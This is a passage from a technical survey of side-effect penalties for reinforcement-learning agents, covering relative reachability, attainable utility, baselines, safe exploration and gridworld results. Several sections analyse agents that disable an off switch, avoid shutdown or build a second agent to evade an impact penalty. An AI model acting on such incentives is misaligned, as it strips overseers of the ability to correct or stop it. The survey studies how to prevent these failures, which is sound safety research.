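Randomness also weakens a guarantee for the later future-task method, which rewards an agent for remaining able to complete a task that it could also have completed by following the default. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment this reward gives the agent no incentive to interfere with the default course of events. In a random environment, their formula treats the agent and an imaginary agent that followed the default as making independent attempts at the task. Suppose both are at S in the trap world, the task is to reach G, and γ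 is close to 1. Both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent could first make its own route to G certain, that probability would rise to 0.5. The reward can therefore give the agent a reason to depart from the default even when its present task doesn't require it.

### Small risks that repeat

A rover that crosses weak ground once risks being trapped only during the crossing, while one that settles there takes the same risk at every step. Suppose the probability of being trapped at each step is h and the trap gives no reward. The agent receives a reward t steps from now only if it has avoided the trap until then, so the reward's weight falls from γᵗ to γᵗ(1 − h)ᵗ. This has the same effect as reducing the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − h).

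*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses the same equivalence in reverse. It models discounting as a chance, at every step, of moving to an absorbing end state.

For a goal that pays 1 at every step while the agent survives, the fraction of attainable utility that remains is

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − h))

A hazard of 1% per step removes about 8% of the attainable utility at γ = 0.9, half at γ = 0.99 and 91% at γ = 0.999. A single 1% risk removes 1% at any discount factor. An AUP penalty for moving permanently onto dangerous ground therefore depends heavily on the discount factor used for the auxiliary goals. A designer also can't tell from the discounted total alone whether an option is dangerous or merely slow to use.

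Reachability mostly fails to reflect this kind of danger. A room one step away across the weak ground has an undiscounted reachability of 0.99, because the agent only has to arrive once. The agent has about a 37% chance of surviving another hundred steps there, but this risk lowers reachability only for places that take many steps to reach. With a hazard of h per step and a horizon of n steps, empowerment over any fixed set of k destinations falls to (1 − h)ⁿ × log₂ k, provided the hazard is the same for every action and the trap reveals nothing about which action the agent took. At a 1% hazard over a hundred steps, empowerment is about 37% of what it would be without the hazard.

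### Weighing rare disasters more heavily

If a penalty is proportional to expected loss, a 1% chance of losing every option counts the same as the certain loss of 1% of them. Designers who consider the disaster worse can make the penalty grow faster than the loss. One way is to average an exponential of the loss and then convert the result back into an equivalent certain loss:

(1/κ) × log E[exp(κ × loss)]

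Here log is the natural logarithm and κ sets the aversion to risk. At κ = 5, a 1% chance of losing everything is equivalent to a certain loss of 0.18, which is 18 times the expected loss, while a certain loss of 0.01 still counts as 0.01. The formula has no natural value for κ, so the designers have to decide how many small losses are as bad as one complete loss.

The same idea breaks the tie between the trap world and the recoverable world. If the designers square each reachability before averaging, the recoverable world still scores 2/3, but the trap world scores only 1/2. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) allows the same operation on people's chances of achieving their goals.

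Researchers have also proposed making an agent cautious in other ways, for example by limiting the variance of its future reward or maximising its reward under the worst plausible model of the world. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that avoids low rewards protects mainly itself. It might avoid getting stuck but still break a vase if its reward doesn't depend on the vase. To protect the vase, the designers would have to make the agent cautious about losing options as well as about low task reward.

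The most extreme rule would penalise each action according to its worst possible outcome. It would forbid almost everything, because most physical actions carry a tiny chance of permanent damage.

### Requiring a likely way back

Moldovan and Abbeel set a limit on the risk instead. Their agent starts from a home state and explores until somebody recalls it at an unknown time. A plan is δ-safe if the agent, once recalled, can get home with probability at least δ. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. The agent picks the δ-safe plan from which it expects to learn most.

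In this formulation, the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. If each outbound step has hazard h and the way home is otherwise safe, the chance of getting home is the same fraction as above, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − h)). At γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, the plan is δ-safe only for δ up to 0.50. A rule that only required each step to be 99% safe would allow this plan.

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety:

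- Designers can't always declare particular states or actions off limits, because the same action may begin both a fairly safe plan and one that is certain to end in a trap.
- It is not enough for every possible version of the world to contain a way home. If the way is up in one version and left in another, the agent may not know which to take.
- The agent can't replace its uncertainty with an average model of the world.

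Averaging over the possible models can make a trap look like a recoverable failure. Suppose the lock on the only door home either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the average model, each try has a 0.5 chance of working, so the agent expects to get home eventually if it keeps trying. In reality, if the first try fails, every later try will too, so the chance of ever getting home is 0.5. The same error affects reachability and attainable utility if the agent computes them from an average model.

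Deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It guarantees safety but rejects some safe plans. In one grid world, the agent could climb at most one level at a time but could drop down any cliff. A move east had an 80% chance of leaving a way back, but the method counted the 20% risk of failure twice, as 40%.

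They also simulated a rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of returning | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
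| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 98% requirement to the average model did just as badly. Among the properly restricted rovers, those allowed more risk learned more, so the best δ depends on what the rover is worth compared with the map. Planning each step took about 6 seconds at the 98% level and 1.6 seconds without a restriction.

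*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers a similar guarantee with less computation. Using its method, the agent explores everything it can reach safely and, with high probability, does not get stuck or break the safety rule.

A return constraint limits the probability of a loss but not its size. At δ = 0.98, it would allow a 1% chance of destroying a building but forbid a 3% chance of cracking a cup. The unreachability penalty also ignores the size of the loss. The return constraint has a second problem, which is that it counts a successful one-way trip as a failure. In the recoverable world, reaching G makes a return to S impossible, so a strict constraint would forbid even the harmless attempts.

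### Traps the agent does not know about

If the agent's model gives a trap zero probability, even a careful risk calculation using any of the three measures won't detect the danger until the agent has fallen in. The agent could avoid everything unfamiliar, but then it would also miss safe opportunities. Krakovna and colleagues' code starts with a similarly pessimistic assumption. It sets the reachability between any two different states to zero until the agent has found a path, so a new state looks like a trap until the agent finds a way out. This doesn't make learning safe, because the agent still finds paths by trying actions at random.

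Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that strong asymptotic optimality, a common standard for good learning, is incompatible with long-term safety. An agent meets this standard if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. The proof assumes that rewards in the true environment cannot stay close to the maximum forever.

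Suppose such an agent stops trying some course of action after a finite number of attempts. Another computable environment would have looked the same so far, but one more attempt there would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would fail the standard in that environment, so to meet the standard it must keep trying every course of action forever. If one of them has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than 1 in 20,000, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue.

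Under the theorem, any event either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible to the agent. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second possibility incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have to lose many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a similar result for a weaker standard based on average performance over time. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet either standard, because no agent could do better from there.

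The result doesn't apply to every agent that learns. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. At γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If it gives 0 at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop trying it. This agent gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best action, and its safety depends on whether its initial probabilities gave enough weight to traps.

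Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it outperformed both a weak mentor and earlier agents that met the asymptotic standard.

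Avoiding unknown traps then depends on the choice of mentor. A human mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, because some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated or unfamiliar that a person would never try them. But if the mentor is willing to step onto the weak ground, Mentee has no other protection against the fall.

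## What if the trap would have closed anyway, or closes later?

Most of the traps so far caught the agent because of something it did. Other losses would have happened anyway, as when a person eats the last slice of cake, and some come long after the action that caused them. The score for such losses depends mainly on which baseline the designers choose. They usually choose one of three:

- The starting state is the state of the world when the agent began.
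- Never acting gives the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- Skipping only the last action gives the state that would exist now if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then waited. Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline, which they call stepwise inaction.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the baselines using a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt, and a hungry person eats it at the end. The agent has other work to do and should leave the dish alone. In a second version, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent's task is to take the vase off the belt.

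Both versions reduce to three states: the object is on the belt, on the counter or gone. An object on the belt is gone one step later unless the agent moves it. The agent can move it between the belt and the counter in one step, but nothing brings it back once it is gone. The table shows the relative reachability penalty at γ = 0.9.

| Baseline | Leaving the object on the belt | Moving it to the counter |
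|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.63 at every step | 0.063 at every step |
| Never acting | 0 | 0.063 at every step |
| Skipping the last action | 0 | 0.063 once |

With the starting state as the baseline, the penalty for leaving the dish is ten times the penalty for taking it, so the agent has a reason to take food from a hungry person. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means departing from the default for some purpose other than the task.

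If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, that reason disappears. But the vase would have broken by default, and an agent that has rescued it is penalized 0.063 at every later step because the broken state is now two steps away. If ten steps remain, the penalties for keeping the vase add up to 0.63. If the agent puts it back, the penalty is 0.03 for one step and zero once the vase has broken. An agent that got its whole reward at the moment of rescue should therefore put the vase back. Undoing one's own work to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

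Skipping only the last action removes both incentives. The agent is penalized once, when it moves the vase, and after that, the default includes the vase on the counter.

The incentive to offset also depends on the deviation measure. Without discounting, moving the object incurs no penalty under any of the baselines, because all three states are still reachable from the counter, so there is nothing to offset. If the penalty also counts gains, the agent receives a penalty of 2/3 at every step for the rescued vase under the never-acting baseline, and the incentive to offset returns. Krakovna and colleagues' trained agents followed the same pattern.

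Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world came to suit people's goals. For the starting state, the assumption is that people have already arranged things well. For never acting, it is that the processes already under way will do so. For skipping the last action, it is that people keep adjusting to what the agent does, so if someone buys flowers for the rescued vase, the flowers become part of the default. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could do severe harm by reversing changes it made long ago, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them.

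### Why rewarding options leads to interference

Designers might try to avoid the choice of baseline by simply rewarding the agent for keeping options open. In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues use a small example to show that this can create interference, and that in the example it does so for most distributions of future tasks. They assume that after each step there is a probability 1 − γ that the agent receives a new task, which is to reach some state i. Task i comes up with probability F(i). Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the result, the reward in state s is

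(1 − γ) × Σ over i of F(i) × R(s; i)

The example is a world with two states, which starts in state 0. The default action leads to state 1, which is absorbing, and another action keeps the world in state 0. From state 0, the reachability of state 0 is 1 and that of state 1 is γ. From state 1, they are 0 and 1. Whichever action the agent chooses, it collects the same reward at the start, so only later steps matter. The discounted total from those steps is

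- γ × (F(0) + γF(1)) if the agent always keeps the world in state 0
- γ × F(1) if it follows the default

The agent does better by blocking the default whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

This holds at γ = 0.9 if task 0 has more than a 1 in 11 chance of coming up, and at γ = 0.99 if the chance is more than 1 in 101. If the tasks are equally likely and γ = 0.9, blocking the default is worth 0.855 and following it is worth 0.45. If state 1 is the one where the person has eaten the sushi, the agent takes the dish because someone might later ask for it.

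### Leaving out tasks that the default rules out

Krakovna and colleagues' repair uses an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the task is worth

γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γ^n′)

If the default makes a task impossible, n′ is infinite and the task is worth nothing whatever the real agent does.

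This removes interference because no policy can earn more from the new reward than the default does. Since max(n, n′) is at least n′, no task can be worth more than γ^n′. An agent that follows the default is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets exactly γ^n′ for every task. The inequality still holds when summed over tasks and time steps. In the two-state world, blocking the default is now worth 0.405, while following it is still worth 0.45. This proof treats n and n′ as fixed numbers, so it covers only deterministic worlds.

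The same formula shows why the method is equivalent to relative reachability in those worlds. For each task, relative reachability gives a penalty of

max(γ^n′ − γⁿ, 0) = γ^n′ − min(γⁿ, γ^n′)

The term γ^n′ depends only on the default, which the agent can't change, so minimising the penalty is the same as maximising the future-task reward. This argument relies on the never-acting baseline, because if the baseline skipped only the last action, the agent's earlier choices would change γ^n′.

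### Harm that arrives later

A baseline that skips only the agent's last action can miss delayed harm. Suppose the vase is safe on the counter and the agent puts it on the belt. The vase is still whole, so without discounting, the penalty is zero. One step later the vase breaks, but it would also have broken if the agent had waited during that step, so the penalty is zero again, even though the agent caused the break by putting the vase on the belt.

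The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from some state onwards. The penalty compares a rollout from the present state with one from the baseline state. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, which is simple but misses harm that arrives after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps:

rollout value(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ over k of γᵏ × V(state after k steps of waiting from s)

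When the vase is on the belt, the two states with a whole vase are reachable now but not from the next step on. At γ = 0.9, each therefore has a rollout value of 0.1, compared with 1 when the vase is on the counter. The penalty for putting the vase on the belt is (0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6, close to the 2/3 for breaking it directly.

Rollouts still fail if the task requires the agent to start a delayed harm that it could later stop. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose a broken vase counts as a loss of 1, ignoring the discount for delay. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase, and the agent gets a penalty of 1. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If the penalty counts only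 losses, closing the door adds nothing either, but it takes an extra step, so the agent walks away. If the penalty also counts gains, saving the vase adds another 1, so the agent's total penalty is 2 if it closes the door and 1 if it leaves it open.

The never-acting baseline handles this case correctly, because the vase would still be whole if the agent had stayed at home. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend it for future tasks. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a similar example of a car. After accelerating, the car keeps moving by default and will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless the agent stops it. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision happens, and then has no incentive to brake.

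Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object to the assumption that the agent never acts again after its present action. For example, an agent that jumps is penalized as though it could not prepare to land. They suggest predicting what the agent would do next. In the door example, the agent would then get no penalty for opening the door if it planned to close it. However, once outside, the agent could abandon the plan without being penalized, so the penalty works only if something makes the agent follow its plan.

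A similar gap appears if the agent builds a second agent. The second agent will act even if the first one waits, so its later actions become part of the default. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that a second agent completely undermines every impact measure that skips only the last action.

### Which effects should the agent undo?

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but designers want only the first. Vika distinguishes them by whether the effect being undone is part of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, whereas keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the rescue. None of the three baselines separates the two cases. The baseline of never acting encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the baseline of skipping the last action encourages neither.

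Vika proposes using the never-acting baseline and using the task reward to protect the task's results. The agent would get a reward at every step while the vase was whole, instead of a single reward for the rescue. In the belt example, a reward of 1 per step would easily outweigh the penalty of 0.063.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the harmful side effects of finishing the task. Some tasks have no clear finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. This last objection is especially awkward because many designers want a penalty partly to keep the agent easy to correct.

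Other proposals limit what the agent may undo. For tasks with rare rewards, Vika suggests restarting the never-acting baseline whenever the agent receives a reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the new default. Naiff and Goel discuss having the agent plan a fixed number of steps and comparing the result with doing nothing over the same period. If the period covered the whole trip out of the house, the agent would have a reason to close the door, but harm after that period would not be counted. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which, to protect the consequences of reaching the goal and allow the agent to undo everything else. This requires a reliable graph and a definite goal.

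### When doing nothing is a crash

A baseline that skips the last action also fails when doing nothing would lead to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the penalty is zero, because the crash would have spilled it too.

An agent can be in one of three states: driving with a full cup, driving after a spill, or crashed. With a full cup it can reach all three, after a spill it can reach two, and after a crash it can reach only the crashed state. If relative reachability counts only losses, the penalty is zero for every outcome, including the crash. If it also counts gains and doesn't use rollouts, the penalty is 2/3 for staying on the road with a full cup, 1/3 for spilling the coffee and zero for crashing, so it favours the worst outcome. Rollouts don't help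 much, because every rollout soon ends in the same crash.

Never acting is a better baseline for a car that starts in a garage, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it is also unsafe if the agent takes over from a person while the car is moving. They argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues disagree, because the baseline is meant to filter out events that the agent didn't cause, and a bad outcome that would have happened without the agent is not the agent's side effect. That reasoning suits the sushi restaurant, where events continue without the agent, but not the car, where doing nothing leads to a crash only because the agent is driving.

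A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is hard to define such a default without reference to the task. In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner suggested training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands control to a person. It was meant for judging performance rather than side effects, but it would work well as a baseline for the car, because a competent driver would keep the car on the road and the coffee in the cup.

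### When the default is shutdown

Being switched off is an absorbing state for the agent, but designers want the agent to accept it. Suppose a person is about to switch off the robot in the four-room house, and the cellar door has no lock. By default, the robot will be able to reach only the "off" state. If it disables the switch, it can reach all four rooms but no longer the "off" state.

Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses gives a penalty of 1/5 for disabling the switch, because one of the five states becomes unreachable. In a house with 99 rooms, the penalty would be 1/100. The penalty would be zero if the robot kept some way of switching itself off. If the measure counts gains as well, the penalty is 1 in either house, because disabling the switch changes the reachability of every state.

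A commenter on Vika's post suggested comparing each outcome with the agent's present state instead. Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. In the four-room house, a penalty on losses would then be 4/5 for accepting shutdown and 1/5 for disabling the switch.

Even an absolute penalty has to look far enough ahead. In an example by Turner and colleagues, an agent will enter the "off" state unless it disables the switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal pays 1 for each step it stays on. They give its attainable utility as 1/(1 − γ) if it disables the switch immediately and γ/(1 − γ) if it first waits one step, because it could still disable the switch afterwards. AUP's one-step comparison then gives a penalty of

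1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

The attainable utility of being off is zero, so a comparison with shutdown would give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the default γ = 0.996. Counted strictly, the agent also gets a reward of 1 while it waits, because it is still on. This makes the one-step penalty zero, so the failure is worse.

The error arises because AUP assumes that after waiting, the agent will act optimally for the auxiliary goal, which includes disabling the switch. Rollouts remove that assumption. The agent stays on if it disables the switch and then waits, but ends up off if it only waits, so comparing the final states of the two rollouts restores the penalty of 250.

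Designers can also protect the shutdown button directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines an auxiliary reward of 1 for states where the button works and 0 for all others. Disabling the button then counts as a loss, even under a truncated penalty. Without this reward, the absolute penalty has a loophole. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can avoid a penalty on gains in its own abilities by building a second agent that has the new abilities instead, but can't avoid a penalty on losses this way.

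### When the default is random

Sometimes nobody knows whether the trap would have closed. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%.

Designers can make the comparison in three ways. They can compare average outcomes with and without the agent. They can compare what happened with a separate random draw of the default. Or they can hold chance events fixed, so that the person who knocks over the vase in one version also does so in the other unless the agent prevents it. The table shows the expected penalty for each, counting a lost vase as 1 and ignoring gains.

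| What the agent does | Difference between averages | Separate random draw | Same chance events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keeps the person out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the person out, then breaks the vase one time in ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Drawing the imagined default separately from the actual run can penalise the agent for doing nothing. The person breaks the vase in 10% of runs, and in 90% of those the imagined default has an unbroken vase. The agent can avoid this penalty by keeping the person out, so the comparison gives it a reason to interfere. Comparing the actual outcome with the average default has the same effect.

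Comparing two averages removes that incentive, but it lets saving one vase offset breaking another. In the last row, in 9% of runs the agent breaks a vase that would have survived, and in another 9% it saves one that would have broken. The averages are identical, so the penalty is zero. AUP's Q-values are averages of this kind, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also compares expected auxiliary values under two beliefs about the state.

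Krakovna and colleagues therefore want the default to be optimal for each fixed set of chance events. This is easy in a simulator, where designers can reuse a random seed, the number from which a program generates its chance events, to run the same episode with and without the agent's action. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe both outcomes in the same case. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, face this problem in medicine, where a treatment that is better on average may still harm some patients. They want to know how often a patient does worse under one treatment than they would have done under another. Data on each treatment separately can't answer this, because the answer depends on how the two outcomes are correlated within the same patient. Under one common statistical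 model, the harm rate is

Φ(−(difference in average outcome)/σ), where σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and ρ is their correlation. Suppose surgery is better than medication by one unit on average, and both standard deviations are one unit. The harm rate is then about 1% if ρ = 0.9, 24% if ρ = 0 and 30% if ρ = −0.9. All three are consistent with the same data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible correlations. Likewise, if the vase breaks in 10% of rooms with an agent and 10% without one, the share of rooms where the agent broke a vase that would otherwise have survived could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

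Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities, following earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. In a chaotic world, even a harmless movement eventually changes the weather, so two runs with the same seed soon diverge, and comparing them would penalise almost every action. Averaging over disturbances that the agent didn't cause removes most of this noise. Fixing the chance events therefore works better when the agent's action leaves most of them unchanged, as in the room with the vase, and averaging works better when the action disturbs all of them slightly.

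### Why empowerment has no agreed baseline

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has the same incentive to interfere as one rewarded for keeping options open. In the sushi example, two-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits while the dish is on the belt and zero once the person has eaten it, so the agent takes the dish.

The future-task method avoids this by leaving out each task that the default makes impossible. Empowerment is a single total, so it has no separate entries to leave out. Designers could penalise a drop in empowerment compared with the default, but that misses one-for-one exchanges, such as saving the sushi and destroying a vase. In a world without randomness, they could instead take the logarithm of the number of states the agent could reach both now and by default. With noise, it isn't clear how to count only those shared states, because the capacity depends on how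 easily all the outcomes can be told apart and doesn't divide into a separate amount for each state. Krakovna and colleagues say they don't know how to define a version of empowerment that avoids interference.

Researchers disagree about whether a safe agent should have more empowerment or less. Turner and colleagues note that Amodei and colleagues (2016) considered minimising it, because an agent with more control tends to cause larger side effects. An agent with that objective would have a reason to enter an absorbing state, where its empowerment is zero.

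## What did agents do when trained with these penalties?

The calculations so far assume an agent that knows its world and plans perfectly. A trained agent has to estimate reachability or attainable utility from experience, and its estimates may be wrong. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers mostly tested the penalties in gridworlds, where an agent moves around a grid one cell at a time. The agents generally learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and updates it as the agent acts.

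### The Box, Sushi, Vase and off-switch worlds

In the 2019 version of the paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues compared the unreachability penalty, relative reachability and attainable utility. They tried each with different baselines, with and without discounting, and with truncated and absolute differences where these apply. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because its estimates did not converge. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, without exploring in the last 1,000. Its behaviour was rated with a score that it never saw, where 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 means the unsafe behaviour that the world tests for. The reported scores are averages over 20 random seeds.

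In the Box world, reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, each move subtracts 1, and the shortest path pushes the box into the corner. An agent with no penalty scored 0. So did every agent with the unreachability penalty, which is the same for both pushes. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored close to 1 with all three baselines. The result shows the advantage of measuring many options rather than one, but it gives no reason to prefer relative reachability to attainable utility.

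In the two conveyor-belt worlds, agents did well without any penalty, scoring 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. These worlds therefore mainly test whether a penalty makes behaviour worse.

| World | Unsafe behaviour | Penalties that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Pushing the box into the corner | Unreachability, with any baseline |
| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility, with the starting state as baseline |
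| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | With the never-acting baseline: discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability and every penalty that counts gains |
| Off switch | Disabling the switch | With the never-acting baseline: relative reachability and attainable utility that count only losses |

Some of the good scores were accidental. With the starting state as baseline, the unreachability penalty didn't make the agent take the sushi, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did. In the Vase world, agents with discounted, truncated attainable utility sometimes left the rescued vase alone, although the never-acting baseline gives them a reason to put it back. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that these agents' estimates had not converged, in which case better training would have made them behave worse.

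In the off-switch world, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch. Krakovna and colleagues report results there only for the starting-state and never-acting baselines, because their code for the third baseline assumed a deterministic world, which this one is not. They also report that the pattern in the table disappears in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

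The experiments gave the penalties two advantages that a real agent would lack. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. Designers who don't know which side effects to expect don't have such a score. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

### Five worlds and an ablation

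In their experiments with AUP, Turner and colleagues used five worlds:

- In Options, the agent should not push a crate into a corner.
- In Damage, it should not bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it should not disable an off switch.
- In Offset, it should not rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt.
- In Interference, it should not stop a pallet on its way to a person.

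Completing the task earned 1 point, and causing the side effect lost 2, a deduction the agent never observed. Each AUP agent learned the values of 30 random auxiliary reward functions over 6,000 episodes, acting entirely at random for the first 4,000. The "model-free" version then acted on its learned values alone. The other versions, and relative reachability, used a perfect model of the world to plan nine steps ahead.

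Turner and colleagues also ran an ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never-acting baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
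| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

AUP was the only method that passed in all five worlds, but the table doesn't show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. The relative reachability agent used the never-acting baseline and counted only losses. AUP also failed Offset when it used that baseline, and Correction when it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues credited AUP's advantage to these design choices, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and the absolute difference.

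They did not run that version, but the 2019 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support part of the prediction. Agents trained with relative reachability did well in Sushi, Vase and Box when the baseline skipped only the last action. They left the off switch alone when the penalty used the absolute difference and the never-acting baseline. Neither paper tested the absolute difference with the baseline that skips only the last action on the off switch.

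Model-free AUP failed Correction because it compared the two actions over a single step, which leaves out most of the gain from staying on. It left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1, and in that range an AUP agent never ends an episode by reaching its goal.

Five auxiliary reward functions were enough for good behaviour in Options. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together, since otherwise they would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals. The number of states that a bad push puts out of reach may explain much of this result. Suppose a push puts half of all states out of reach and the discount factor is close to 1. Each random goal then has a 1 in 2 chance of losing its best state, so the chance that all five goals keep their best states is only 1 in 32. If the push removed 1%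 of the states, that chance would be 95%.

A low discount factor made the auxiliary goals depend heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurred a large penalty. A discount factor very close to 1 made the auxiliary goals slower to learn. The best value in Options was about 0.996.

### Tasks that require irreversible acts

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues added two worlds where the agent can't complete its task without doing something irreversible. They adapted them from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes but cannot pull them. In Soko-coin-2, the agent has to collect two coins in a room with two boxes, and Soko-coin-3 has three of each. A coin disappears when the agent collects it, so collecting the first coin makes the starting state unreachable. The side effect is pushing a box into a position the agent can't recover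 it from.

The experiments compared an agent with no extra reward, an agent with a reward for being able to return to the starting state, and agents with the future-task reward. In a deterministic world, the future-task reward with a baseline creates the same incentives as truncated relative reachability. This paper's Vase world differs from the earlier one. The vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, but the agent can walk around it.

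| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin-2 | Soko-coin-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The figures are side effects per episode, averaged over the last 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the return reward protected the vase, but in the other three worlds, where the agent has to give up the starting state, they caused no fewer side effects than agents trained with no extra reward. The exact future-task agents walked around the boxes, because some possible future tasks involve moving them.

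The learned version is more useful as a guide to larger worlds, but it was less reliable. It used one small network for the agent's current state and another for the goal, and combined their outputs to estimate how soon the agent could reach the goal. It spoiled 22% of boxes when there was one box, 27% when there were two and 35% when there were three. In Sushi, it interfered in 64% of episodes without a baseline and 5% with a baseline.

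Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty weight more realistically than in 2019. They used the largest weight at which the exact agent still earned its full task reward, or at which the learned agent earned at least 90% of it. Designers can apply this rule without knowing the side effects in advance. For AUP, Turner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent becomes useful.

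### Empowerment and chance

None of these three papers trained an agent with a penalty on lost empowerment, so their experiments rank only reachability and attainable utility. Empowerment misses one-for-one exchanges and depends on how designers encode the actions, but the papers support these objections with arguments, not experiments.

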